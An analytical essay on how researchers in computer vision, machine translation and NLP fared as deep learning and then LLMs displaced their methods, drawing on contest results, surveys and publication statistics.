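R-CNN came from researchers who knew object detection well, and much of its method was older than its neural network. It used selective search, which came from the Amsterdam researchers whose detection system R-CNN beat. Its box correction followed a similar step in part models, which had also trained their classifiers on the background regions they were most likely to mistake for objects. The team used an existing tool to sort R-CNN's mistakes into types, found that badly placed boxes were the most common, and added the box correction in response.

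Small choices made by hand still mattered. To train an SVM to detect cars, researchers had to decide how much a region could overlap a car and still count as background. Girshick and colleagues set the limit at 0.3, measured as the area shared by the region and the car's box divided by the total area the two cover. The Amsterdam group's limit of 0.5 would have lowered their mAP by five points, and a limit of zero would have lowered it by four.

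Results from the ImageNet contest's 2013 detection task show that researchers who understood detection could still get much more out of a convolutional network than those who simply applied one. Five of the entries that used such networks scored 1.0%, 11.5%, 19.4%, 19.6% and 22.6%, while an entry that drew on part models scored 10.5%. R-CNN, run later on the same test, reached 31.4%.

The collaboration also made switching easier. Donahue and Darrell had entered the 2013 classification contest with Yangqing Jia, and the R-CNN team built its network with Jia's open-source library, Caffe. Girshick and Malik could therefore work with people who already had the software running. They also didn't need a company's computers, because fine-tuning on the contest's detection data took 13 hours on one graphics processor.

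The paper ends by calling classical vision tools and deep learning "natural and inevitable partners", but its experiments suggest the partnership was partly temporary. When the team replaced the SVMs with the network's final layer, the score fell only from 54.2% to 50.9%, and they thought further adjustments might close the gap.

### Four groups after AlexNet

The table uses the contest records to follow teams that relied on handcrafted features in 2012. It gives their top-5 classification errors.

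| Group | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Andrew Zisserman) | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Amsterdam (Koen van de Sande, Cees Snoek) | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Tokyo (Tatsuya Harada) | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |
| Xerox and INRIA (Perronnin, Cordelia Schmid) | 27.1% | not listed | not listed |
| Contest winner | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The Oxford and Amsterdam groups both beat AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet score within a year. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in the 2013 competition, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Experience with handcrafted features gave no obvious advantage in classification. Andrew Howard, who entered alone from his own consultancy, finished ahead of both groups with an error of 13.6%.

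The Amsterdam group adopted deep learning gradually. Its entry won the 2013 detection task by encoding handcrafted colour features in a new way and then rescoring the results with a convolutional network.

The wider field didn't switch to neural networks immediately either. The best paper award at CVPR 2013, a leading vision conference, went to a method that used part models to detect 100,000 kinds of object on a single machine. Li and Krishna must therefore be exaggerating when they write that within a year of AlexNet almost every AI paper was about neural networks.

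According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error in the contest fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, and the organisers then retired the classification task. Researchers who had learned to compete on that task with networks had to find harder problems within five years of AlexNet.

### Individual careers

Girshick was an early adopter of deep learning and largely gave up a method he had helped to build. In November 2011 he was the contact for the part-model software, according to its download page, *Discriminatively Trained Deformable Part Models*. In September 2013 *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, which he wrote with Felzenszwalb and other colleagues, still described part models as state of the art. His R-CNN paper appeared two months later, reporting that R-CNN beat a newer release of the same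 software by more than 20 points. He didn't discard the older idea altogether, since the paper suggests running part models on top of learned features.

Malik had been in the field much longer. Lazebnik's slides list Malik's 1990 work on aspect graphs among the dead ends, along with his 2001 work on grouping contours and textures, which is marked with a question mark. Amsterdam's 2011 contest entry used a fast type of SVM that Malik had developed with a colleague. R-CNN therefore replaced a style of system he had contributed to, though some of his earlier approaches had already fallen out of use.

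Zisserman's record is similar. In the early 1990s he worked on geometric invariants, which are also on the list of dead ends. He then co-wrote a standard textbook on the geometry of multiple views, and in 2012 he led a team that used SIFT and Fisher vectors. Two years later he and Karen Simonyan entered networks with up to 19 layers, came second in classification and won the task of locating a single object. The Berkeley team put one of these networks into R-CNN and raised its score on the 2007 test from 58.5% to 66.0%.

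Simonyan was on the Oxford team in all three years and may have done much of the hands-on work. A senior researcher can adapt partly by recruiting people who learn the new method, and an author list doesn't show how much of the method the senior researcher learned.

Harada's group had the best handcrafted classifier of 2012 and was the slowest to adopt deep learning of the three groups that kept competing. Its classification error in 2014 was still higher than AlexNet's in 2012, but its detection entry that year drew on R-CNN, which uses a neural network. One group isn't good evidence that success with an old method delays the change to a new one.

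The team from NEC Labs and its university partners that won the ImageNet competition in 2010 split up. Five of its twelve members appear again in the 2013 and 2014 lists of entrants, at NEC, IBM, the University of Illinois and a one-person consultancy. The consultant, Fengjun Lv, entered a system that drew on AlexNet and had an error of 17.4%.

Andrea Vedaldi, who developed the VLFeat library, moved to a new problem. He was on Zisserman's teams in 2012 and 2013, and by 2014 he was reconstructing images from networks' internal representations. In the paper on that work, he and Mahendran also rewrote HOG as a network.

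**Unclear cases.** Perronnin and Schmid aren't among the contest's listed entrants after 2012. Lowe and Felzenszwalb are never listed, although other teams built on their methods. These absences don't show that any of them left the field, because someone who moved to video or to reconstructing 3D scenes would also be missing from these lists. 3D reconstruction was a natural move for a specialist in matching points between photographs.

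Teams kept using Perronnin's method, Fisher vectors, in the contest after he stopped competing. Russakovsky and colleagues write that systems based on it performed strongly every year up to 2014, when a Korean team that combined it with AlexNet had an error rate of 13.9%.

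## What became of statistical machine translation researchers?

The statistical translation researchers who ran the field's yearly competition are the easiest to follow. They mostly stayed in translation and changed methods twice, to neural networks around 2016 and to LLMs in the 2020s. The first change was bigger than the arrival of hybrid systems in speech recognition, because a single network replaced almost every part of a translation system at once.

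### How phrase-based translation chose a sentence

Phrase-based translation was the leading form of statistical machine translation. To translate a foreign sentence f, the system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

p(f | e) × p(e).

The translation model, p(f | e), measures how well the English accounts for the foreign words, and p(e) is the language model's probability for the English sentence. Speech recognisers used the same rule, with sounds in place of the foreign sentence.

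Suppose the system has to translate the French "il fait froid", which word for word means "it makes cold". With invented probabilities, two candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | p(f \| e) | p(e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| it makes cold | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| it is cold | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

The literal candidate matches the French twice as well, but the more fluent one is four times as likely in English, so it scores twice as high overall.

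The translation probabilities came from a phrase table. To build it, a program matched words across a large collection of sentences and their translations, mainly by how often they appeared together. It then collected matching sequences of words, which researchers called phrases even when they weren't grammatical units. If "of course" occurred 300 times in the English text and was matched with "bien sûr" 180 times, the table gave p(bien sûr | of course) = 180 / 300 = 0.6. To translate a sentence, the decoder split it into phrases, looked up translations for each and tried them in different orders, with a penalty for moving phrases far from their original positions. There were too many combinations to check, so it kept only the most promising partial translations as it went.

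In practice, researchers gave the two probabilities different weights by raising each to a power, and they tuned these weights on a small set of sentences held back from training. In the example, if the translation model has a weight of 1 and the language model a weight of w, "it is cold" wins only when 4^w is greater than 2, so the translation depends on whether w is above 0.5.

Researchers usually tuned their systems for the highest BLEU score, which measures what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also appear in a human translation. If the output is "it is cold today" and the human translation is "it is very cold today", all four words match and so do two of the three pairs, but neither of the triples does. BLEU multiplies the four shares together, so this good sentence scores zero. Researchers therefore calculated BLEU over a whole test set, and the score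 was little use for judging any particular sentence.

Word alignment, phrase tables, reordering, language models, tuning and decoding each had their own specialists.

### The shock of scale in 2005

The language models in these systems were n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word by counting how often it follows the few words before it. If "it is" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "cold" follows it 20 times, then p(cold | it is) = 0.02. But most possible sequences never occur in the training text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^15 triples, far more than any collection of text could contain, so more text kept improving the estimates. This text only had to be in English, with no translations.

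That suited Google, which held a copy of much of the web. From 2005 it used n-gram models much larger than university groups could build. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, call this the first era of large language models.

Smaller groups responded partly by sharing work. Philipp Koehn and colleagues released Moses, an open-source phrase-based system, so new groups could start from a working translator. Others found ways to store n-gram counts in much less memory, or worked on problems that counting did not solve, such as translating between languages with very different word order. In hindsight, Saphra and colleagues consider such gaps in scale temporary.

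A yearly contest at the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) gave everyone the same test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) traces the contest to 2006, when Koehn and Christof Monz wrote the report on the first edition.

The shock of 2005 ended smaller groups' chance of building the biggest system, but it did not make their methods obsolete. Specialists in phrase-based translation could continue that work for another ten years.

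### One network in place of the whole system

Neural networks first entered translation as extra scores inside phrase-based systems, much as speech researchers had used them alongside Gaussian mixture models. Then in 2014 groups at Google and the University of Montreal published systems that translated with a neural network alone. Their design, the encoder-decoder, has two halves. The encoder reads the foreign sentence and turns it into a list of numbers. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time, and at each step gives every word in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the foreign sentence and on the words already written:

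p(e | f) = p(first word | f) × p(second word | first word, f) × …

If the network gives "it" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8 and then "cold" 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The formula makes most of the old components unnecessary. The decoder replaces the language model because each word's probability depends on the words before it, and it replaces the phrase table because that probability also depends on the foreign sentence. There are no separate scores to balance, so the old kind of tuning is no longer needed.

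Early versions translated long sentences badly because the encoder had to fit every sentence into a list of numbers of the same length. The Montreal group addressed this with attention, which lets the decoder draw on the foreign words with varying weights, a kind of soft word alignment.

At WMT, people judged translations of texts that the organisers had chosen, so no group could pick a test that suited its own system. Neural systems caught up with phrase-based ones in the 2015 and 2016 contests and then overtook them. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in late 2016. That same year, the workshop became the Conference on Machine Translation, dropping "statistical" from its name but keeping the abbreviation WMT. The call for papers from WMT (2026) still lists "MT models (neural, statistical etc.)" among its topics.

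### Why some groups moved within two years

The University of Edinburgh had been a centre of phrase-based translation. In 2016 Rico Sennrich, an early-career researcher there, and his colleagues Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch entered neural systems that were among the best in that year's WMT translation contest.

Part of their success came from English-only text, which phrase-based systems had used in large amounts through the language model. An encoder-decoder had no obvious use for this text because it trained on sentence pairs. Sennrich and his colleagues trained a second system to translate from English into the foreign language and ran the English text through it. They then added the resulting pairs of machine-made foreign sentences and real English ones to the training data, a method called back-translation. People who had spent years watching n-gram models improve with more text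 had good reason to look for something like it.

Several things made the change easier for groups like this one. The problem and the test stayed the same, and the new networks needed the parallel texts these groups had already collected. A university could also still train a competitive network on its own graphics processors. Groups that entered the competition every year saw how far their phrase-based systems had fallen behind. These are inferences from how the two methods work and from a few well-known groups. Specialists in reordering or phrase extraction may have had a harder time.

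### Koehn and Knowles's objections, and what became of them

Koehn examined the new method critically. In 2017 he and Rebecca Knowles compared neural and phrase-based systems and reported several areas where the neural ones did worse or behaved oddly. Neural systems did much worse when there was little parallel text to learn from. They also did worse on very long sentences and on types of text that their training data had not covered, where they could produce fluent translations that had little to do with the original.

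Scarce data has become a much smaller problem for many languages. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) compared its new translation model with its previous one on translation to and from 64 less-resourced languages. When these languages were paired with Chinese, the score rose from 63.9 to 91.5 out of 100, close to the new model's 94.1 on 33 better-covered languages. Two LLMs scored the translations and Tencent ran the test itself, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

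Systems translating into a language with a larger neighbour can still produce the larger language instead. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given a film dialogue to translate from English into Kazakh and produced fluent Russian. All three automatic scores the team used rated the Russian above every real Kazakh translation. Without a separate program to identify the language, the team's method would have chosen text in the wrong language for 162 of 3,277 documents. In 2026 the conference also ran contests for Creole languages and for languages of northeastern India, which suggests that researchers don't consider the problem solved.

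**Unfamiliar domains.** Progress here is harder to judge because the tests have become more difficult. Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems of 2025 still had trouble with non-standard language and specialist terms. Speech was the hardest domain, probably because the participants received automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Similarly, in Kanojia and colleagues' figures for 2026, human judges gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents that came with video or screenshots.

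**Long sentences.** Contestants now translate whole documents. In the 2025 test, the English literary passages averaged 117 words, or about ten sentences, and literary text was the easiest domain.

### Who was still there in 2025 and 2026

The annual WMT reports offer a rough way to follow people. Koehn and Monz wrote the 2006 report, Chris Callison-Burch was first author from 2007 to 2012, and Ondřej Bojar of Charles University in Prague was first author from 2013 to 2018, while the field switched to neural methods. Koehn, Monz and Bojar all co-wrote the 2025 report. Callison-Burch did not, but neither did the two people who led the reports from 2019 to 2021, after neural networks had taken over, so a missing name doesn't show that someone failed to adapt.

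This is a tiny sample of unusually influential people. Competition organisers can also keep their role through any change of method, since they test systems and need not build them. Franz Och, who led Google's translation research in the n-gram years, and Kevin Knight, another leading figure of the statistical period, are not on the 2025 list either, but that doesn't show whether they left the field.

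The 2026 programme, listed on Machine Translate's volunteer-edited page *WMT26*, shows more clearly what some of them now work on. It lists Koehn as an author of at least five papers. Three are reports on shared tasks, and one, written with a single co-author, is about changing the style of a text by translating it into another language and back. The fifth, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), written with seven colleagues, presents a method for people to evaluate several translations at once. Much of his recent work is therefore on testing and data, which matter whatever method is dominant.

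Hermann Ney, whose group at RWTH Aachen worked on both speech recognition and statistical translation, is the last author of a paper on how fine-tuning LLMs for translation can make them less able to follow instructions about how to translate. Hieu Hoang, one of the main developers of Moses, has a paper on simultaneous translation, in which a system starts translating before the speaker has finished.

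Bojar co-authored several entries, including Charles University's systems for the general translation task. Monz leads the Amsterdam group, which moved furthest from its earlier methods.

### The second displacement

Translation researchers now compete with general LLMs, which can translate even if their developers had no particular interest in translation. The 2024 WMT report had the subtitle "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

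In 2025 Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 translation systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers collected from LLMs and online translation services. Most participants used LLMs, usually by fine-tuning an existing one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was the best system overall and beat the others in 14 language pairs. Professional human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs.

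For most language pairs, the judges used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a person marks each mistake in a translation as minor or major and then scores the text from 0 to 100. These judgements did not match the automatic scores. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but did considerably worse than the top systems when people judged it.

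Human translators did better in 2026. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results from the published judgements and found that human translation from scratch had the highest average. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's output, came eighth if every passage counted equally and second if every document did, because a speech document was a single passage while a software document could have up to 37. These results don't show that human translators have regained ground since 2025, because human translations were available for only six of the sixteen language pairs they covered, and different systems were judged on partly different texts.

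Their data can also be used to compare general LLMs with smaller open models, most of them specialised for translation. For each document the team had picked the most promising of several machine translations, mainly using automatic scores. The judges gave an average of 81.4 to picks from GPT-5.5 or Gemini and 65.2 to picks from the smaller models. The passages where a smaller model was picked were no harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's entry scored about 82 to 83 on both sets. The automatic scores had repeatedly led the team to choose the worse translation.

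Specialised models may still have a future. Tencent reports that Hy-MT3 beat every general model it tested when the models answered without reasoning, averaging 88.5 over four benchmarks. With reasoning on, the strongest general models scored higher, including GPT-6.1-Sol at 92.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.8. Microsoft's translation service scored 71.1. But one of Tencent's two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also a contestant. With reasoning on, it ranked first when it was the judge and fourth when a different LLM was. Hy-MT3 beat the other models that answered without reasoning under both judges, which makes Tencent's main claim more believable.

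The Amsterdam group's entry trained no translation model at all. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, with Monz as the last author, describe how it worked:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash translates the text, then tries seven times to improve on its previous version, which gives eight candidates. GPT-5.4 does the same.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares each pair of candidates from the same model, twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges can favour whichever translation comes first. The candidate with the best record of wins and losses goes through.
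3. The judge then compares each model's winner with the other model's candidates, and the one with the better total becomes the entry.

This takes 142 comparisons per text, while a full tournament of all sixteen candidates would take 16 × 15 = 240. Wu and colleagues trace the voting scheme to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the thirteenth century.

Koehn and Knowles found in 2017 that neural systems could get worse when the decoder considered more candidates, because the translation with the highest probability was often not the best one. The Amsterdam method avoids this by using a separate evaluator to choose the translation. Kanojia and colleagues count the entry among the six strongest in the contest, so a university group could still get close to the top. But the group depended on two companies' models, whereas Edinburgh had trained its own in 2016.

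LLMs have also begun to replace the tools that translation researchers built to measure translation quality. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods could rank eight translations of the same text, using translations from the 2025 contest that people had already scored. They measured agreement with the human ranking on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. For English to Chinese, the best specialised automatic metric scored 5.2, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing translations in pairs, scored 22.4. For English to Russian, the figures were 8.6 and 30.6. For Chinese, the LLM picked the translation people liked best only about one time in five, compared with one time in eight for a random guess.

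## What did large language models do to language researchers' careers?

Unlike the earlier changes, LLMs made many researchers' problems obsolete as well as their methods, so a student writing a thesis on a language task could find that ChatGPT already did it. Outsiders could use the strongest systems but not examine them, because they were private products. Most established researchers kept publishing, and more of their papers appeared at general machine learning conferences. Nobody has measured how many researchers left the field because of LLMs.

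### How separate tasks became one

Until about 2018, natural language processing (NLP) consisted of many tasks, each with its own datasets, systems and specialists. Some researchers worked on parsing (finding a sentence's grammatical structure) and others on named entity recognition (picking out the names of people, places and organisations). To build a sentiment classifier for film reviews, a researcher collected reviews, labelled each one positive or negative, and trained a system that could do only that task.

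A language model can do the same job by predicting the next word. Suppose it reads "The plot made no sense. Overall, this review is" and gives "negative" a probability of 0.30 and "positive" 0.02 (the numbers are invented). The model has classified the review as negative, and nobody had to label any reviews or train a classifier. If the text ends with a request for a French version of the review instead, the model translates it the same way.

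In April 2025, Quanta Magazine drew on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers to trace how LLMs changed the field in stages. In 2017 a Google team introduced the transformer, the network design behind later LLMs. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembers one of its inventors stressing that the design used no insights from language. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a research team that dismissed transformers as a passing fad.

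BERT, which Google released in October 2018, learned from large amounts of text by guessing missing words. Researchers then fine-tuned it for each task on labelled examples. They kept working on the same tasks but used BERT in place of their own models, much as vision researchers had done with convolutional networks. Julian Michael, then a PhD student and now an alignment researcher, recalls that people dropped many projects when BERT came out. According to *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited BERT in 2021.

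GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor and could take on a new task without fine-tuning. Nazneen Rajani, who had done her PhD in the field, found that she could teach it a task with three or four lines of plain English. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, who had once led the reports on the yearly translation contest, got early access and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could now reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". This was his impression rather than a test result, but he had worked on many of these tasks himself. Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick by asking it logic questions, and had to admit that he had failed.

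### Research on a company's product

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's code. Researchers paid to send the model text and receive its output through an API, which lets one program use another. When methods changed earlier, researchers could build the new systems themselves, as the Berkeley vision group and Edinburgh's translation group did.

Researchers argued about whether testing models like GPT-3 counted as science. Some dismissed it as "API science" because outsiders could not reproduce the results. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalls that colleagues frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3. Others replied that researchers had to study the strongest systems, whoever owned them.

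Gururaja and colleagues heard the same disagreement in their interviews with 26 researchers. One compared LLMs to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine most institutions cannot build but a whole field uses. The comparison is imperfect because the collider is a public project. Most interviewees doubted that experiments on a model they could not see inside were scientifically valid. In response to such concerns, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released a fully open model, OLMo, in 2024.

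### What researchers expected in 2022

In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The published results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers in the previous three years in \*ACL venues, the field's main conferences and journals.

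Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on the question of scale. One statement held that existing techniques, given all the data and computing power that could become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, and 51% thought it would require strong assumptions built in by experts. Respondents had guessed lower figures for both. Many people with linguistic expertise therefore valued that expertise more than they thought their colleagues did.

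These statements are still hard to settle, since one covers anything built before 2100 and the other is true if even one important problem fits it. Translation seems unlikely to be that problem, because a general LLM was the best system in the 2025 contest.

In a survey of language researchers, 74% of respondents said private firms had too much influence on the field, including 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry. The survey reached only about 5% of the researchers who qualified for it. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and over a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

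### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute told Quanta Magazine that, in a day, many of the problems a large share of researchers were working on disappeared. EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, met about a week later, and he remembers someone asking whether it would be the last NLP conference. Attendees asked one another over lunch and in the corridors what was left to work on.

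Rajani was then at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and software. She recalls her manager telling her within days that the company had fired some of its research team. Those who stayed would have to choose between pre-training (building a model from scratch on large amounts of text) and post-training (turning such a model into one that follows instructions). Until then they had mostly chosen their own projects. She disliked the change, but went on to write what she calls the recipe book for reproducing ChatGPT in open source, which helped her raise money for a start-up.

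PhD students had less protection than their supervisors. Callison-Burch observed that tenure helps at such a time, and that some students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, said that those who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, because some topics now required only applying a language model. Nobody he knew left, but he saw some "quiet quitting", by which he meant stalling or becoming cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered dropping out but decided to stay.

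Students a year or two into a thesis had invested heavily in a single task and had little other work to show. Callison-Burch, by contrast, had worked on several tasks, had a permanent job, and had already been through the shock of GPT-3. New students had less to lose than those partway through a thesis. Julie Kallini, who started her PhD at Stanford in 2023, found the period uncertain but concentrated on the fundamentals of machine learning.

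### What happened to the old tasks

By the end of 2024, over 75% of ACL papers focused on LLMs, according to *LLLMs* (2025). *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) found that the share of main-conference papers mentioning language models at least once rose from 35% at ACL 2020 to 84% at EMNLP 2023. The share grew steadily, by about five points per conference, so interest in language models was spreading well before ChatGPT.

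Research on older language tasks declined at different rates. *Drift Inspector* (2026) used an automatic system to sort the claims in 748 EMNLP papers from each year between 2020 and 2025 into topics. Parsing's share fell by 4.9 percentage points, or 97%, which works out to about 38 papers in 2020 and one in 2025. Translation, dialogue and question answering each lost between 3.7 and 4.4 points. Work on agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, grew more than tenfold. Claims about the declining tasks still appeared in papers on other subjects.

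A small group of specialists can keep working on an old task at its usual rate while the task's share of conference papers shrinks. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked the number of papers at ACL itself. LLM papers rose from almost none before 2022 to about 445 in 2025, while papers on named entity recognition and grammar correction stayed few but stable in number. Across \*ACL venues, the total grew from about 975 papers in 2015 to over 8,700 in 2025, and most of the growth was in LLM research.

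The changes in research on African languages were more mixed. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) found that papers on named entity recognition fell from 18 in 2023 to 5 in 2024, while papers on text generation rose from 17 to 40. These counts are small and cover only one year's change.

### Rogers's and Bender's objections

Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen doubts that LLMs were a paradigm change. She told Quanta Magazine that researchers had been training models on large amounts of text and reusing what the models learned for other purposes since at least 2013, and in her view that principle has not changed. She isn't worried about her field, because she doesn't think language is a solved problem. As a young postdoctoral researcher, she had accepted that her group would work on BERT because everyone else did. When GPT-3 came out, she considered building another benchmark but saw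 no point, since evaluating one company's model would be what she called "product testing for free".

Rogers is right that the principle is older than LLMs, but specialists still had work adapting the earlier models to each task. GPT-3 largely removed that work. Potts, who used to work on sentiment classification, says that questions researchers once considered central have become peripheral. His description fits a paradigm change, since the questions changed as well as the methods.

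Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the field's direction. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They compared it to a very intelligent octopus that learns to imitate human messages without understanding life on land. Bender then wrote a paper with Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, and others about the dangers of ever larger models. McCoy and several others Quanta Magazine interviewed remember the field dividing into camps for and against LLMs.

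Bender, then the ACL's president, titled her address to its annual meeting *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (2024). She accepted that machine learning provides useful techniques, but she was concerned that the focus was shifting towards "AI" and away from questions such as how languages differ and how they represent information. Yoav Goldberg, another prominent researcher, wrote in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (2024) that he was somewhat surprised to agree with some core parts of her argument. A computational linguist replied in ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?* that stronger boundaries between linguistics, NLP and machine learning would make all three poorer.

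Better scores don't refute Bender's argument about meaning, because she never claimed that a model could not produce fluent text. Her argument helps researchers who study language itself, since a working chatbot does not answer their questions, but it doesn't help those whose task an LLM now does well enough.

There is some evidence that many researchers share her view of the field's purpose. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which Rogers co-wrote, surveyed 303 researchers in NLP, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% considered current LLM-based systems intelligent, and 16.2% said that developing intelligent systems was one of their research goals. The first figure may be out of date because models have improved a great deal since then, but research goals probably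 change more slowly. The debate continued in July 2026, when Phil Resnik told the ACL's annual meeting that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe", meaning that the commercial success of LLMs had thrown the research community out of balance (Language Log, *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, 2026).

### Have researchers seen this before?

Several of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed between November 2022 and May 2023 thought the field went through a cycle every few years. After an important paper, many researchers apply the new method to every available task. Interviewees called this "land grab stuff" and considered it easy, although it often earned the most citations. Once the obvious applications run out, researchers study the method's flaws, look for more efficient versions and try new designs, until one of these designs starts the cycle again. Many interviewees found this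 later work more interesting, so a researcher who misses the first stage can still do well in the second.

The interviewees also saw changes that had no precedent. Research groups used to write their own software, but now almost everyone used the same libraries and the same few models, some of which only a company could change. New students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months, which presumably makes years of experience with older tools less of an advantage.

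One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them. This account is second-hand because the team interviewed only people with at least three relevant publications, and they acknowledge that their participants had succeeded and persisted in the field.

### Where established researchers publish now

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) has the best count of what established researchers did. Jurgens collected about 142,000 papers from 23 conferences and journals and used an LLM to identify those on language topics by their titles and abstracts. He then followed 4,181 people who had published at least three such papers between 2015 and 2020, making up at least half of their output, and at least one between 2021 and 2026.

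For each person, he compared the share of papers in each type of venue before and after the end of 2020. For example, going from 6 of 10 papers in main conference tracks to 4 of 10 is a fall of 20 percentage points. The table gives the average changes.

| Type of venue | All papers | Papers as first or last author |
|---|---|---|
| \*ACL main conference tracks | −19.2 points | −21.0 |
| \*ACL Findings | +14.8 | +12.0 |
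| \*ACL workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| \*ACL journals | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| General machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and others) | +8.6 | +5.6 |
| Broad AI conferences (AAAI, IJCAI) | −4.6 | −4.8 |

In 2020, the ACL introduced Findings, a second tier for papers that reviewers consider sound but not strong enough for the main track. Most of the fall in the main tracks therefore reflects papers that stayed within the \*ACL family at a less prestigious level, and the family as a whole lost only 9.0 points. Changes in shares should add up to zero, but those in each column don't, so their exact sizes are less certain than their directions.

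Some of the fall at \*ACL venues probably comes from the method, because people picked for publishing heavily on language in one period will tend to look less focused on it in the next. Jurgens repeated the calculation with shorter periods and found a fall of 17.2 points between 2015–2017 and 2018–2020, even though GPT-3 did not exist for most of that time.

The rise at general machine learning conferences is easier to believe. It was only 1.7 points in that early comparison but 9.0 points when he compared 2020–2022 with 2023–2025. This evidence also has weaknesses, partly because these conferences expanded quickly and could accept more papers. In a hand check, about a fifth of the papers there that the LLM had classed as language research did not belong in that group. The category also includes the Conference on Language Modeling, founded in 2024, where publishing is hardly a departure from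 language research.

The shift was about the same size for junior and senior researchers but differed by citation record, which Jurgens measured with the h-index (someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The \*ACL share fell by 13.0 points for the quarter of researchers with the lowest h-index and by about 4.7 for the quarter with the highest. The two groups gained about the same amount at machine learning conferences.

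### New topics or new habits?

A researcher may start publishing at a different conference because they changed topic or because they sent the same kind of paper somewhere else. Jurgens separated these two causes with a standard calculation from labour economics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a group's papers are on older tasks and 20% are on LLMs, and that the group sends 10% of the older-task papers and 40% of the LLM papers to machine learning conferences. The overall share going to those conferences is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16%. Later the group splits its papers evenly between the two topics, and the rates rise to 20% and 50%. The overall share is now 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35%, a rise of 19 points. With the new mix of topics but the old rates, it would have been 25%, so the change in topics accounts for 9 points and the higher rates within each topic account for the other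 10.

The result depended on how finely Jurgens divided the topics. With broad labels, habits explained 58% of the rise at machine learning conferences. With 50 narrower groups of papers, topics and habits each explained about half. The narrower groups are more informative because about three-quarters of the papers fell under a single broad label, "Artificial Intelligence". With the narrower groups, changed topics also explained practically all of the decline at \*ACL venues.

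Specialists who kept to older tasks moved away from \*ACL venues the least. The share of translation, question answering and summarisation papers published at those venues held steady or rose, while the share fell for the two large groups of papers on LLMs.

### Newcomers and the citation premium

New language researchers also shifted from \*ACL venues towards general machine learning conferences. Jurgens studied 3,568 people with at least three first-author language papers, the earliest published between 2019 and 2024. Of those who started in 2019, 84% published most of their first three such papers at \*ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The share publishing mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5% to 21%. Jurgens found a similar decline at \*ACL venues in a smaller group of 1,228 declared PhD students, even after allowing for where their supervisors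 usually published, although he could identify a supervisor's record for only 31% of them.

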